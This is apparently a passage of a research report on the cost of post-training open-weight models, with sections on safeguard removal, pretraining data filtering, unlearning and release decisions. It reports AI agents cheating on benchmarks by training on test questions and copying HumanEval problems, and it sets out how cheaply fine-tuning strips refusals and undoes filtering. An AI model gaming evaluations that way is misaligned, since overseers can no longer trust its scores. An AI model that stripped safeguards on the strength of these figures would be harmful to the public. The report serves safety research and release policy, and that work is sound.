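The comparison favours the agents because each run trains a model for one benchmark, so the seven scores in the TrainExplorer column come from seven separate models. A developer, by contrast, spends thousands of processor-hours on one model that has to converse, reason, write code, handle many languages and behave safely. Rank and colleagues make the same point about their best result, in which an agent raised Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's version scored 67%.

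TrainExplorer also uses benchmark scores to pick its final model, then tests that model on the same benchmark three more times. In one search the best AIME score reached 33.3%, but none of the final models averaged above 26.7%. Repeating the test corrects for a lucky run but not for having chosen the model on those same 30 questions.

The rules forbid agents to train on the benchmark's questions, alter the scoring program or submit someone else's model. A language model checks each run's code, and a run that breaks the rules gets the untrained model's score. Such checks matter most for function calling. The "train" portion of the BFCL dataset on Hugging Face contains the test questions, and one OpenAI agent trained three of the four starting models on it. The checker flagged 12 of 84 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the original paper, for breaking the rules. In one of them, the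 agent had copied HumanEval problems and renamed the functions.

Rank and colleagues also counted it as contamination when an agent studied the questions a model had failed and wrote training data to match. One of TrainExplorer's agents comes close to this by comparing results question by question after every attempt, so some of TrainExplorer's gains may come from fitting the benchmark. Larger models might also give different results, since they usually know more before post-training begins.

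### Abilities the model already has

If training mostly brings out existing abilities, it should work best where the pretrained model can already do the task when someone asks in the right way. The benchmark results allow a rough check. For each benchmark, the share of the gap that a method closes is

share = (score − pretrained score) ÷ (official score − pretrained score)

| Benchmark | Closed by examples in the prompt | Closed by TrainExplorer |
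|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 76% | 101% |
| GSM8K | 63% | 90% |
| GPQA | 53% | 67% |
| HealthBench | 21% | 64% |
| Arena-Hard | 19% | 63% |
| AIME 2025 | 11% | 47% |
| BFCL | 0% | 99% |

In the first six rows, the more that examples in the prompt achieved, the more training achieved. These results come from only one model, and the two columns are not fully independent, because either method can recover points the model lost by answering in the wrong format. Guessing would score 25% on GPQA, so the pretrained model's 13.4% must include many answers that the scoring software couldn't read. Rank and colleagues expected the early gains on their benchmark to come mostly from fixing such problems, and later gains to require RL or imitating a stronger model.

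Function calling doesn't fit the pattern. Adding examples to the prompt didn't help, but training closed almost the whole gap. BFCL requires the exact function name and argument values, and a model that already writes Python probably has little left to learn except the required form. A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, looked for the hidden ability directly. When fine-tuning stops a model from using an ability, it may have added a small transformation that hides the ability, deleted it, or strengthened another ability that takes its place. These possibilities are hard to tell apart in a large model, so the researchers used small models whose workings they understood. They built some with Tracr, software that converts a written program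 into a model's weights, and trained others on text from artificial grammars.

Fine-tuning rarely changed the underlying ability. It usually added a minimal transformation on top, which the researchers call a wrapper. When the model was trained further on a task that used the hidden ability, it began using that ability again within a few training steps. Suppose a model can count the letters in a word, and fine-tuning teaches it to reply "I don't know" instead. If its early layers still do the counting, further training only has to restore the original reply, whereas a model that had lost the ability would have to learn to count again from the beginning.

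This explains why removing refusals costs about a dollar, and why 100 harmless examples were enough to defeat the RepNoise safeguard. It also explains why harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, as Jain and colleagues warned. It is consistent with the LIMO results too, where the same worked solutions helped the newer Qwen model far more than the older one.

The wrapper evidence comes from small artificial models, in which an ability may be unusually easy to separate from its use. The researchers also studied language models trained on simple stories, but these are still much simpler than a commercial assistant. The reasoning is also circular if people call an ability latent because it was easy to bring out, then say it was easy to bring out because it was latent. Separate evidence is needed to show that the ability was already there. Yue and colleagues, for example,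 let the base model attempt each problem hundreds of times.

Some things a model lacks are also easy to add, such as a single fact, or vision that comes from an existing image encoder. The effort depends more on how much is missing, and whether another network can supply it, than on whether anything is missing at all.

### Bits per attempt

The amount a model still has to learn can be measured in bits of information. Training it to imitate a worked solution can supply information at every token, while RL, as in the 13-parameter experiments, supplies only a score for each attempt. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) estimates that RL supplies about one bit per attempt.

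The argument for the RL figure depends on how the usual methods change the weights. Each attempt produces an update of the form

update = (direction that makes this attempt more likely) × (score compared with the average)

The training software can calculate the direction without knowing whether the attempt succeeded. Everything the model learns about success has to come through the second factor. If attempts simply pass or fail, and a fraction p of them pass, the average information per attempt is at most

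H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Learning whether an attempt succeeded provides, on average, 1 bit of information when half the attempts succeed, 0.08 bits when one in 100 does, 0.0015 bits when one in 10,000 does, and zero when none do.

In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. Each attempt could supply at most one bit, so the whole run could supply at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. If only one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, the limit would be about 470 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter, which has 3 million parameters, can easily store either amount. Consistent with this, rank-1 adapters did as well as full fine-tuning in RL. In supervised training on large datasets, low-rank adapters did worse than full fine-tuning once they ran out of capacity.

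The same count for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained with RL alone, gives 5.3 million attempts and so at most 5.3 million bits. Pretraining supplies far more information. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. That is an upper limit on the information per token, which drops to about 11 bits for a model that has learned only how common each token is.

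Counting bits of information explains several costs that the elicitation account does not. Adding a profession's knowledge takes far more training than adding one fact because there is far more to store. Imitation trained a coding agent for much less than RL did because every token of a stronger model's recorded steps contains information. RL is expensive on long tasks because an attempt 100 times as long costs at least 100 times as much, while the final score still provides only about one bit. This is probably part of why Cursor needed so much computing for Composer and added hints at the point of each mistake.

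However, a count of bits gives only the minimum amount of training needed, and real training can take far more. Yang and colleagues' library contained at most 22 million bits, but their model trained on 455 million tokens of synthetic text and still missed more than four in ten questions. Even if the model had learned everything in the library, it would have learned less than a twentieth of a bit per token. The limit of one bit per attempt may apply only to the RL methods in common use, since Thinking Machines notes that other methods could learn from what happens during an attempt as well as from its score.

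Some bits are also more useful than others. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that describes itself as speculative, points out that RL can produce large gains in as few as ten steps, even though it looks hopeless when judged by the number of bits it supplies. Fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts supplies far more bits but works less well. The essay's explanation is that RL's few bits all concern success at the task, while most of the bits in a text do not. Morris and colleagues explained their 13-parameter results in a similar way.

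On this view, RL can make only small changes, so it needs a starting model that is already close to the goal. According to the essay, this is why developers increasingly continue pretraining on relevant material before RL, as Cursor did with Composer. The continued pretraining supplies most of the information.

### Elasticity

Neither explanation accounts for why a change might be easier to make in one direction than the other. Teaching a model to refuse might be easier or harder than teaching it to stop refusing, even if both take similar amounts of information. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, attribute such differences to elasticity, a model's tendency to drift back towards behaviour learned in pretraining.

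Their theory treats a model as a program that compresses its training data, since predicting text well and compressing it well are equivalent. When new data disturbs the model, the theory says that

size of dataset × change in the model's KL divergence from that dataset

is about the same for each of the earlier datasets. The researchers compare this to a stiff spring and a weak one joined end to end. The same pull stretches the weak one more. If pretraining used 15 trillion tokens and post-training used 1 billion, a small amount of further training would disturb what the model learned in post-training about 15,000 times as much.

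That number depends on strong assumptions. The theorem requires the data to follow a particular statistical distribution, which the researchers list as the theory's main limitation. It also assumes the model is trained on all the data together, whereas fine-tuning happens after the rest of training, and research on forgetting shows that the most recent data can have an outsized influence.

To test the idea, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on one dataset and saved copies 1, 2 and 3 after one third, two thirds and all of the data. Each copy then answered a set of new questions. In forward alignment, they trained copy 1 on the answers from copy 2, which continues in the direction of the original fine-tuning. In inverse alignment, they trained copy 2 on the answers from copy 1, which moves it back towards the pretrained model. They did the same with the other pairs.

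The training loss was lower for inverse alignment in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of copies. For Llama 2 7B on general instructions, the loss was 0.159 going back from copy 2 to copy 1 and 0.202 going forward. Many of the differences were much smaller. On safety data, the losses for the same pair were 0.273 going back and 0.281 going forward, and the smallest difference of all was between 0.1719 and 0.1721.

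A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean the change was easier, because loss also depends on how predictable the text is, and an earlier copy may write more predictable answers. The experiment didn't measure how many examples or how much computing each direction needed. It also compared stages of one short fine-tuning run, which is very different from undoing a developer's full post-training.

A second experiment is closer to what a downstream actor might do. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The fall was steep at first and then levelled off. Both effects were stronger in larger Qwen models, across sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues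 found the same pattern with positive and negative film reviews. But a pretrained model doesn't produce negative reviews by default, so some of the fall may just be the model learning the new examples.

Elasticity would explain why the refusals developers train into a model are so easy to remove, and why dispositions from pretraining survived post-training in Tice and colleagues' experiments. It would also explain why a small Gemma model kept writing docstrings after its training examples stopped including them. It explains less well why, in Tice and colleagues' other result, the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI systems ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. And if the total amount of pretraining data were decisive, 6,400 news articles should hardly have shifted Llama 2's answers about China. Llama 2 was trained on little Chinese text, so the amount of earlier text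 on the same subject is probably a better guide than the total. The theory doesn't apply to a longer context window or a new image encoder, because there is no earlier behaviour to return to.

### Costs by property

The best single guide to how hard a property is to change is how much the model still lacks to reach the desired level. Task complexity is meant to measure roughly this gap. Elasticity is a less certain factor, and it applies mainly to behaviour that conflicts with pretraining.

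Unless otherwise stated, the table gives the cost of one successful training run at $4 per H100-hour. It excludes failed attempts and, except where noted, the cost of data. The figures come from models of different sizes, so differences of a factor of two or three between rows mean little.

| Property | Typical cost | Level reached | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and tone | under $1 | a usable assistant style | strong, though single habits can persist |
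| Stable character | a few dollars | a classifier usually recognises the persona, even after an ordinary reply | moderate: three small models |
| Opinions on one subject | $2 to $60 or more | most test answers change, but old views survive in some languages or at low precision | moderate: outside tests disagree with the developer's |
| Removal of refusals | about $1 | compliance with most harmful requests, with little loss of ability | strong: 21 models and thousands of public copies |
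| Disposition under pressure | about $700 | misaligned choices fall from 34% to 15% | weak: one study with written scenarios |
| One fact, asked directly | under 1 cent | the right answer, with errors on related questions | moderate |
| One belief, applied and defended | $200 to $400, plus about $1,000 for text | the model usually keeps it when challenged | moderate: isolated claims only |
| A small library | $1,330, plus about $2,300 for text | 56% on questions, below the 60% from retrieval | moderate: one collection |
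| A profession's knowledge | $4,000 to $65,000 | a specialised legal or medical model | weak: costs estimated from token counts |
| Competition mathematics | $28 | 50% on AIME 2024, from 27% | moderate: 30 problems and a strong starting model |
| Competition mathematics, near the early-2025 frontier | about $21,000 | 73% on AIME 2024 | moderate: needs a stronger model to copy |
| Function calls | $1 to $40 | close to the official model on one benchmark | moderate: small models and some cheating |
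| Software repair | $75 to $3,000, at $2 an hour | 34% to 47% of SWE-bench Verified | moderate: needs a stronger model to copy |
| Long coding tasks | tens of millions of dollars | 61% on Cursor's own test, from 36% | weak: based on the company's statements and an assumed token count |
| Longer context window | $240 to $7,000 | accepts 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, with accuracy falling as inputs grow | strong for accepting long inputs, weaker for using them |
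| Image input | about $420, at $2 per A100-hour | 78.5% on questions about photographs | strong, though models miss fine detail |
| Speech input | $64 to $96 | answers spoken questions, without training on tone of voice | moderate: the developer's own figures |

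## Can a developer make a property costly to change?

A developer can make knowledge more expensive to restore than refusals are to remove by leaving the relevant text out of pretraining, but for the models tested so far, the computing still costs less than 100 dollars. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining, which costs about a dollar for a model with 8 billion parameters. Leaving out the text raised the cost to about 50 dollars for a model of similar size, not counting the cost of finding suitable text for retraining. Nobody has measured the cost for the largest models. Filtering pretraining text does much less to control a model's values or manners.

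### Removing knowledge or leaving it out

A developer can try to remove knowledge of a subject from a model after training, which researchers call unlearning. One of the stronger methods, circuit breaking, trains adapters that scramble the model's activations on text about that subject and preserve them on other text. The knowledge usually stays in the weights, as it did with RepNoise and TAR, so retraining only has to make it accessible again. If the developer instead filters the subject out of the pretraining data, someone modifying the released model has to teach it the subject.

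O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, compared the two approaches. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, some with text on a group of biology topics and some without it. These topics are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves, and serve as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

The filter has two stages. First, a keyword search checks each document for terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then processes the rest and removes any it classifies as being on the unwanted topics.

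The classifier used 0.83% as many operations as training the model. Training costs about 75,000 dollars by the formula, so the classifier would cost about 600 dollars. However, the whole filtering run occupied 80 H100s for a day and a half, which would cost about 11,500 dollars at the usual price. Counting operations leaves out the time processors spend waiting. But a developer needs to filter a dataset only once and can then train any number of models on it.

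O'Brien and colleagues filtered the first 500 billion tokens for both main filtered models by keyword search alone, discarding every flagged document, about 8.4% of the total. For the last 50 billion tokens, they used the classifier for one model and continued with keywords alone for the other.

Filtering did not measurably lower scores on general tests. On the unwanted topics, the filtered models did no better than chance when they rated each possible answer separately. The researchers needed this stricter test because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option questions. They had stopped training once the models passed about 50% on those questions, so even the unfiltered model probably contained fairly little knowledge of those topics.

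### Ten thousand steps in dollars

O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood this retraining more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Circuit breaking failed quickly even after training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which did not change the filtered models' scores.

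Each step is small, so ten thousand of them use only 305 million tokens, or 0.055% of the number used in pretraining. Training 6.9 billion parameters on that many tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 10 H100-hours, which costs 42 dollars. Maiwald and colleagues use the running times in *Deep Ignorance* to estimate that one full retraining run takes about 10 hours on an H200, which costs 50 dollars at 5 dollars an hour.

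The longest attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried cost 50 dollars. Maiwald and colleagues treat this as the price of undoing the safeguard, but complete recovery could cost somewhat more. O'Brien and colleagues agree that the amount is small in absolute terms, and they point out that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand.

### Filtering single tokens

Filtering out whole documents removes harmless text and still misses unwanted passages. An article on farming might contain one sentence about vaccines, and the filter has to keep or drop the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They chose medicine as the subject to remove and tried to preserve related knowledge, particularly biology.

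One version, loss masking, leaves the medical words in the text but gives them a loss weight of 0, as in the tool-use example, so the model reads them without learning to predict them. The other, removal, also sets their loss weight to 0 but replaces the words with a placeholder. Both versions preserved more biology knowledge than document filtering did for the same reduction in medical knowledge.

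To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford asked how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. Training that model costs roughly $1,300 by the formula, so with token removal it predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained for 19 cents. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The figure of 7,000 is uncertain because it probably depends on extending the curve below the range they tested. Their smallest model, with 61 million parameters, took about 1/900 as much computing as the largest.

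The slowdown shows how little medical knowledge the model has on release, but not how much training it takes to teach it that knowledge afterwards. To measure this, Rathi and Radford retrained each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, a leading unlearning method. Undoing loss masking took three times as many. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many, a much smaller advantage over unlearning than in *Deep Ignorance*. The two papers used different unlearning methods, and Rathi and Radford tested how well models predicted medical papers, while *Deep Ignorance* tested how well they answered questions.

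Token filtering also depends on good labels. Rathi and Radford labelled a sample of text using features from a sparse autoencoder, then trained a 224-million-parameter classifier to label the rest. When they flipped some labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing everything that looks even slightly suspicious, but the model then learns less about other subjects.

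### Protein models

Developers of biological models also use filtering. Maiwald and colleagues tested it on protein language models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each trained on about 315 billion tokens. Their widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the sequences. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11%.

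The filters affected viral proteins much more than other proteins. One test compared the models' predictions of how mutations affect a protein with laboratory measurements. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the average correlation on viral proteins by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 with all viral proteins removed. On other proteins, the gain was 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it. In the 650-million-parameter model, a wider filter that removed 42 times as many sequences had only 1.6 times the effect on viral prediction error.

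Further training on the missing proteins undid most of this. The table shows how much training a filtered model needed to predict viral proteins as well as an unfiltered model of the same size, for the widest filter and the hardest group of viral proteins. The token counts and shares follow from the paper's compute figures. Each entry is a range because the researchers tested the models only at intervals.

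| Parameters | Recovery tokens | Share of pretraining tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 260 to 390 million | 0.08 to 0.12% | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 920 million to 1.05 billion | 0.29 to 0.33% | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 790 million to 1.3 billion | 0.25 to 0.42% | $47 to $79 |

The two smallest models recovered before the first test, at a cost of less than 15 cents. The largest recovered model was also nearly as good a base for later work as the unfiltered model. After the two had the same training on laboratory data, their correlations on viral proteins were within 0.001 of each other.

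Even training on permitted data weakened this safeguard. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap on one set of viral tests and 33% on another. By contrast, training on Wikipedia taught the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* nothing about the missing topics. The safety of ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems to depend on how closely the permitted data resembles what the developer removed.

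### Suppression during pretraining

Since filtering only withholds information, researchers have tried adding something to make relearning harder. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with false information about the unwanted topics to the last stage of training. This gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the documents taught the models enough about the general subject to guess better.

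Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success by training models to predict the unwanted text badly. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered data, they took one step in the opposite direction on a selection of the discarded medical documents:

ordinary step: new weights = weights − η × (gradient of the loss on permitted text)
suppression step: new weights = weights + c × η × (gradient of the loss on medical text)

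Here η is the learning rate and c sets the suppression strength. An ordinary step lowers the loss, while a suppression step raises it. The extra steps make training about 2% longer.

The next table gives the number of tokens, in millions, that each model needed before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The RMU and suppression columns are for models whose developers had also filtered out medical documents.

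| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | RMU | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression made recovery take 20 times as many tokens as document filtering alone (2.09 million versus 0.10 million), with little change in the model's predictions of other text. But training a model of that size on either amount costs very little, about 4 cents for the larger and about a fifth of a cent for the smaller.

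A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a short novel, far too little to teach a model medicine, so much of the apparent recovery is probably the model adjusting to the style of medical papers. Glarou and Jaggi also measured how well the two largest models predicted correct answers to medical questions. On this test, the suppressed models were still behind the merely filtered ones after retraining on 0.08% as many tokens as in pretraining, well after they had caught up on medical papers.

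### How recovery cost scales

Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less retraining to recover, as a share of the computing used in pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues found that the share of pretraining tokens rises with size, and say that this contradicts the earlier result. The choice of unit makes no difference here, since the cost per token cancels out when both stages train the same model. In both cases, the measure is roughly

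share = recovery tokens ÷ pretraining tokens

Maiwald and colleagues pretrained every model on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford increased the number in proportion to model size, which is the usual way to get the most from a computing budget. Suppose a model four times as large needs twice as many recovery tokens. Recovery tokens as a share of pretraining tokens would then double under the first approach and halve under the second. The same behaviour can therefore make the share rise in one study and fall in the other.

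This probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, which largely followed Rathi and Radford's setup, the number of tokens needed for recovery after document filtering fell slightly as the models grew ninefold, whereas in the protein models it rose with size. Maiwald and colleagues attribute the rise to larger models starting further behind the unfiltered version, even though they learn faster. Longer pretraining widened that gap, and their protein models had far more training for their size.

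The evidence that the share rises with model size is also weaker than it looks. The share clearly rises from 150 million to 650 million parameters, but the ranges for 650 million and 3 billion overlap, so the 3-billion-parameter model might have needed fewer tokens than the 650-million-parameter one. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance could also account for some of the differences.

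Cost in dollars is more predictable, because a model ten times as large would cost ten times as much to retrain even if the number of recovery tokens stayed the same. For Inkling, which uses 41 billion weights per token and had 45 trillion training tokens, the results from *Deep Ignorance* suggest two very different prices:

- If recovery took the same 305 million tokens, it would cost about 250 dollars.
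- If recovery took the same 0.055% of pretraining tokens, it would need about 25 billion tokens and cost about 20,000 dollars.

Both estimates extend one result to a far larger model of a different design, and neither includes the cost of assembling enough memory to hold that model. The true cost could also be lower than either estimate. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from a few examples that slip past the filter, so filtering could become less effective again beyond some model size.

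### Finding the data

The strongest argument for filtering may be that an attacker has to pay for data as well as computing. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on an existing research collection, whose makers reported spending more than $200,000 on the documents and accompanying test questions. O'Brien and colleagues infer that good data for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, and that truly dangerous material could be even harder to collect.

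Filtering helps only when the data is hard to find. The 200,000 dollars included writing the questions, so the documents alone may have cost much less. Medical papers and most protein sequences are public. A developer can filter out only what it has already collected, and much of that came from the open web. Filtering should therefore work best for knowledge that is scarce or scattered, particularly if other organisations also restrict access to it. O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the text they filtered out.

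If recovery requires billions of tokens, a small collection of documents may not be enough. The 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* came from two passes over the same 24,453 documents. Reaching 25 billion would require more than 160 passes, many more documents, or synthetic text. Nobody has shown how well that many passes would work, though Yang and colleagues found that repeating a small library made their model worse.

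Lack of skill is a weaker barrier. Some people who might want to retrain a model don't know how, as Maiwald and colleagues note, but a one-dollar run takes much the same skills as a 50-dollar one. AI agents can also increasingly do the work, as they did in the post-training tests described earlier.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Someone can give a filtered model the missing information in the prompt instead of retraining it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and tested models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, because they could still use facts they had never learned in training.

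Circuit breaking was better at stopping this, because it interferes with how a model processes the subject, even when the prompt contains the information. Combining it with filtering therefore covered more kinds of attack than either method alone. No combination held up when the model was retrained and then questioned with the abstract in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in this situation, since anyone who has found the document can read it without help. This argument is reasonable for a single fact in a clear abstract, but less convincing for scattered or technical material, which a capable model could explain and combine. On a hosted service, the same weakness can be useful, because the provider could run one filtered model for everyone and give approved customers access to a database of sensitive material.

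### Knowledge, values and manners

Filtering training data has worked much less well against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from another project whose developers had removed harmful text from the training data. These models did not consistently resist retraining better than models trained on unfiltered data. Two other groups found that models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to manipulate through prompts.

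O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in how much precise information a behaviour needs. A model can't state the melting point of an obscure compound if it has never read about it, and a filter can remove the few documents that contain such facts, whereas rudeness and obedience can emerge from almost any text. Good examples may shape such tendencies better than filtering does. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, adding stories about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices much more than removing discussion of AI did.

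A developer may also want a filtered model to refuse questions on the missing subject instead of making up answers. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think token removal helps the model tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That would be enough to recognise medicine as a whole, but it may not be enough for rules that treat one branch of medicine differently from another, because the filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease.

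### Removable parameters

A developer who filters the training data gets only the restricted model, and has to train again to make a second version for trusted users. The developer can instead confine the sensitive knowledge to particular weights during training, then delete those weights from the version that everyone can download.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call their version of this GRAM. They add a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer, alongside the layer's main block. For input h, the combined output is

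output = main(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

where each m is 1 if that module is switched on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology, for example, the software switches on the virology module and always updates it. It updates the shared weights only some of the time, so most of what is specific to virology ends up in the module. On general text, the software always updates the shared weights and sometimes switches on a random module, so that the model learns to work with or without it.

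The researchers tested GRAM on children's stories, with four topics assigned to modules. They measured performance as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. With a topic's module switched on, GRAM averaged 0.95 on that topic, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. With the module switched off, GRAM scored 0.61 on one topic, compared with 0.65 for filtering. Both scores stayed well above zero because stories on different topics share most of their language.

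GRAM also nearly matched filtering on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between restricted and unrestricted models grew with model size on the removed subjects and stayed small elsewhere. With filtering, a general model and four versions with one extra subject each would take five training runs. GRAM produces them all in one, with a fifth of the training compute.

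Confining knowledge to certain weights may also work better than data filtering when labels are imperfect. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) used a related method to confine biology to certain weights in a model trained on Wikipedia. The method removed biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering did. An analysis of the training updates also found that unwanted examples still mainly changed the designated weights when they were unlabeled. If a filter had missed those examples, they would have changed weights throughout the model.

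The evidence that such models resist retraining is still limited. Roland and colleagues found that GRAM resisted it about as well as filtering and much better than unlearning, but they retrained on only about half a million tokens for each subject. One pass over those tokens costs about 5 cents for their largest model, and O'Brien and colleagues used 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues expect a larger budget to bring back some of the missing ability, as it does with filtering. The developer also has to delete the modules before publishing the weights, because otherwise anyone who downloads the weights can switch the modules on.

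## What do these costs mean for release decisions and intended behaviour?

Anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals for about a dollar and keep nearly all of its abilities. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should therefore judge the model by what it can do after others have adapted it. Refusals and other intended behaviour still matter, because most users have no reason to change them. But they protect against careless use much better than against a determined attacker, because the attacker needs only one altered copy.

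### Assessing the adapted model

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, its open-weight model family, in August 2025, it tested a version fine-tuned to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes the work. For biology, OpenAI collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning while it could browse the web. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

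The adapted gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" capability level in both fields under OpenAI's safety framework. gpt-oss might let people do slightly more in biology than other open-weight models do, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The comparison with o3 checks the model against a fixed limit, since o3 is below "High" and anything weaker should be too. The comparison with other open models measures how much more harm people could do with this model than with those they can already download.

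Thinking Machines Lab assessed Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, mainly by how much risk releasing them would add. According to *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company's own tests covered hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful requests to agents, and harmful prompts paired with harmless lookalikes in 17 languages. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users.

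The company accepts that refusals are not a lasting safeguard once weights are public, so it fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran the weapons and hacking tests on them. These versions were still comparable to existing open-weight models, and the company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

This was an easier test to pass than OpenAI's. Training a model to comply only removes its refusals, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to get better at the dangerous tasks. That kind of training can be cheap too, as it was for Shen and colleagues' software-repair agent, and an attacker might train a model to hack in a similar way. The company's post gives no scores for Inkling, so outsiders can't tell from it how close the model came to failing.

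Results like these would be easier to compare if developers stated how much they spent adapting the model. Even a well-funded test covers only the methods available at the time. Because OpenAI can't take back the gpt-oss weights, someone who adapts the model in 2027 can train it to copy models that did not exist when OpenAI tested it.

### Added risk and the rising baseline

The reasoning behind the added-risk test is that if attackers can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another one prevents little harm and deprives everyone else of its benefits. But each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the best open model completes 20% of a set of dangerous tasks, and developers treat an improvement of up to 3 percentage points as marginal. After n releases that each use the full allowance,

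best open model's score = 20% + n × 3%

Ten releases would raise the score from 20% to 50%, even though every developer would have passed the test. Allowing no increase would keep the score at 20%, but tests are too imprecise to rule out small increases, and OpenAI released gpt-oss although it might have been a marginal advance in biology.

Developers who don't apply the test can raise the baseline much faster. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June 2026. Its hacking abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. In July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which CAISI found to be better at hacking than GLM-5.2. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which CAISI ranked as the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. An equally capable model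 would have failed a strict added-risk test in July but passed it in September, because GLM-5.3 had raised the baseline.

Open models have also been catching up with closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models at hacking by 4 to 7 months. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

A fixed limit stays the same when someone else releases a stronger model. A developer that keeps to one will sometimes withhold a model that is no more dangerous than those already available, which achieves little if no other developer does the same. The case for a fixed limit is much stronger if other developers would also keep to it, or if governments applied it to everyone.

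Thinking Machines calls a finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". The company also considered whether Inkling's image and audio input, its accessibility or the ease of customising it could make harmful abilities easier to use. A new model that only matches the best existing one can still add risk if it runs on a laptop and the existing one needs a data centre.

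### Positions on open weights

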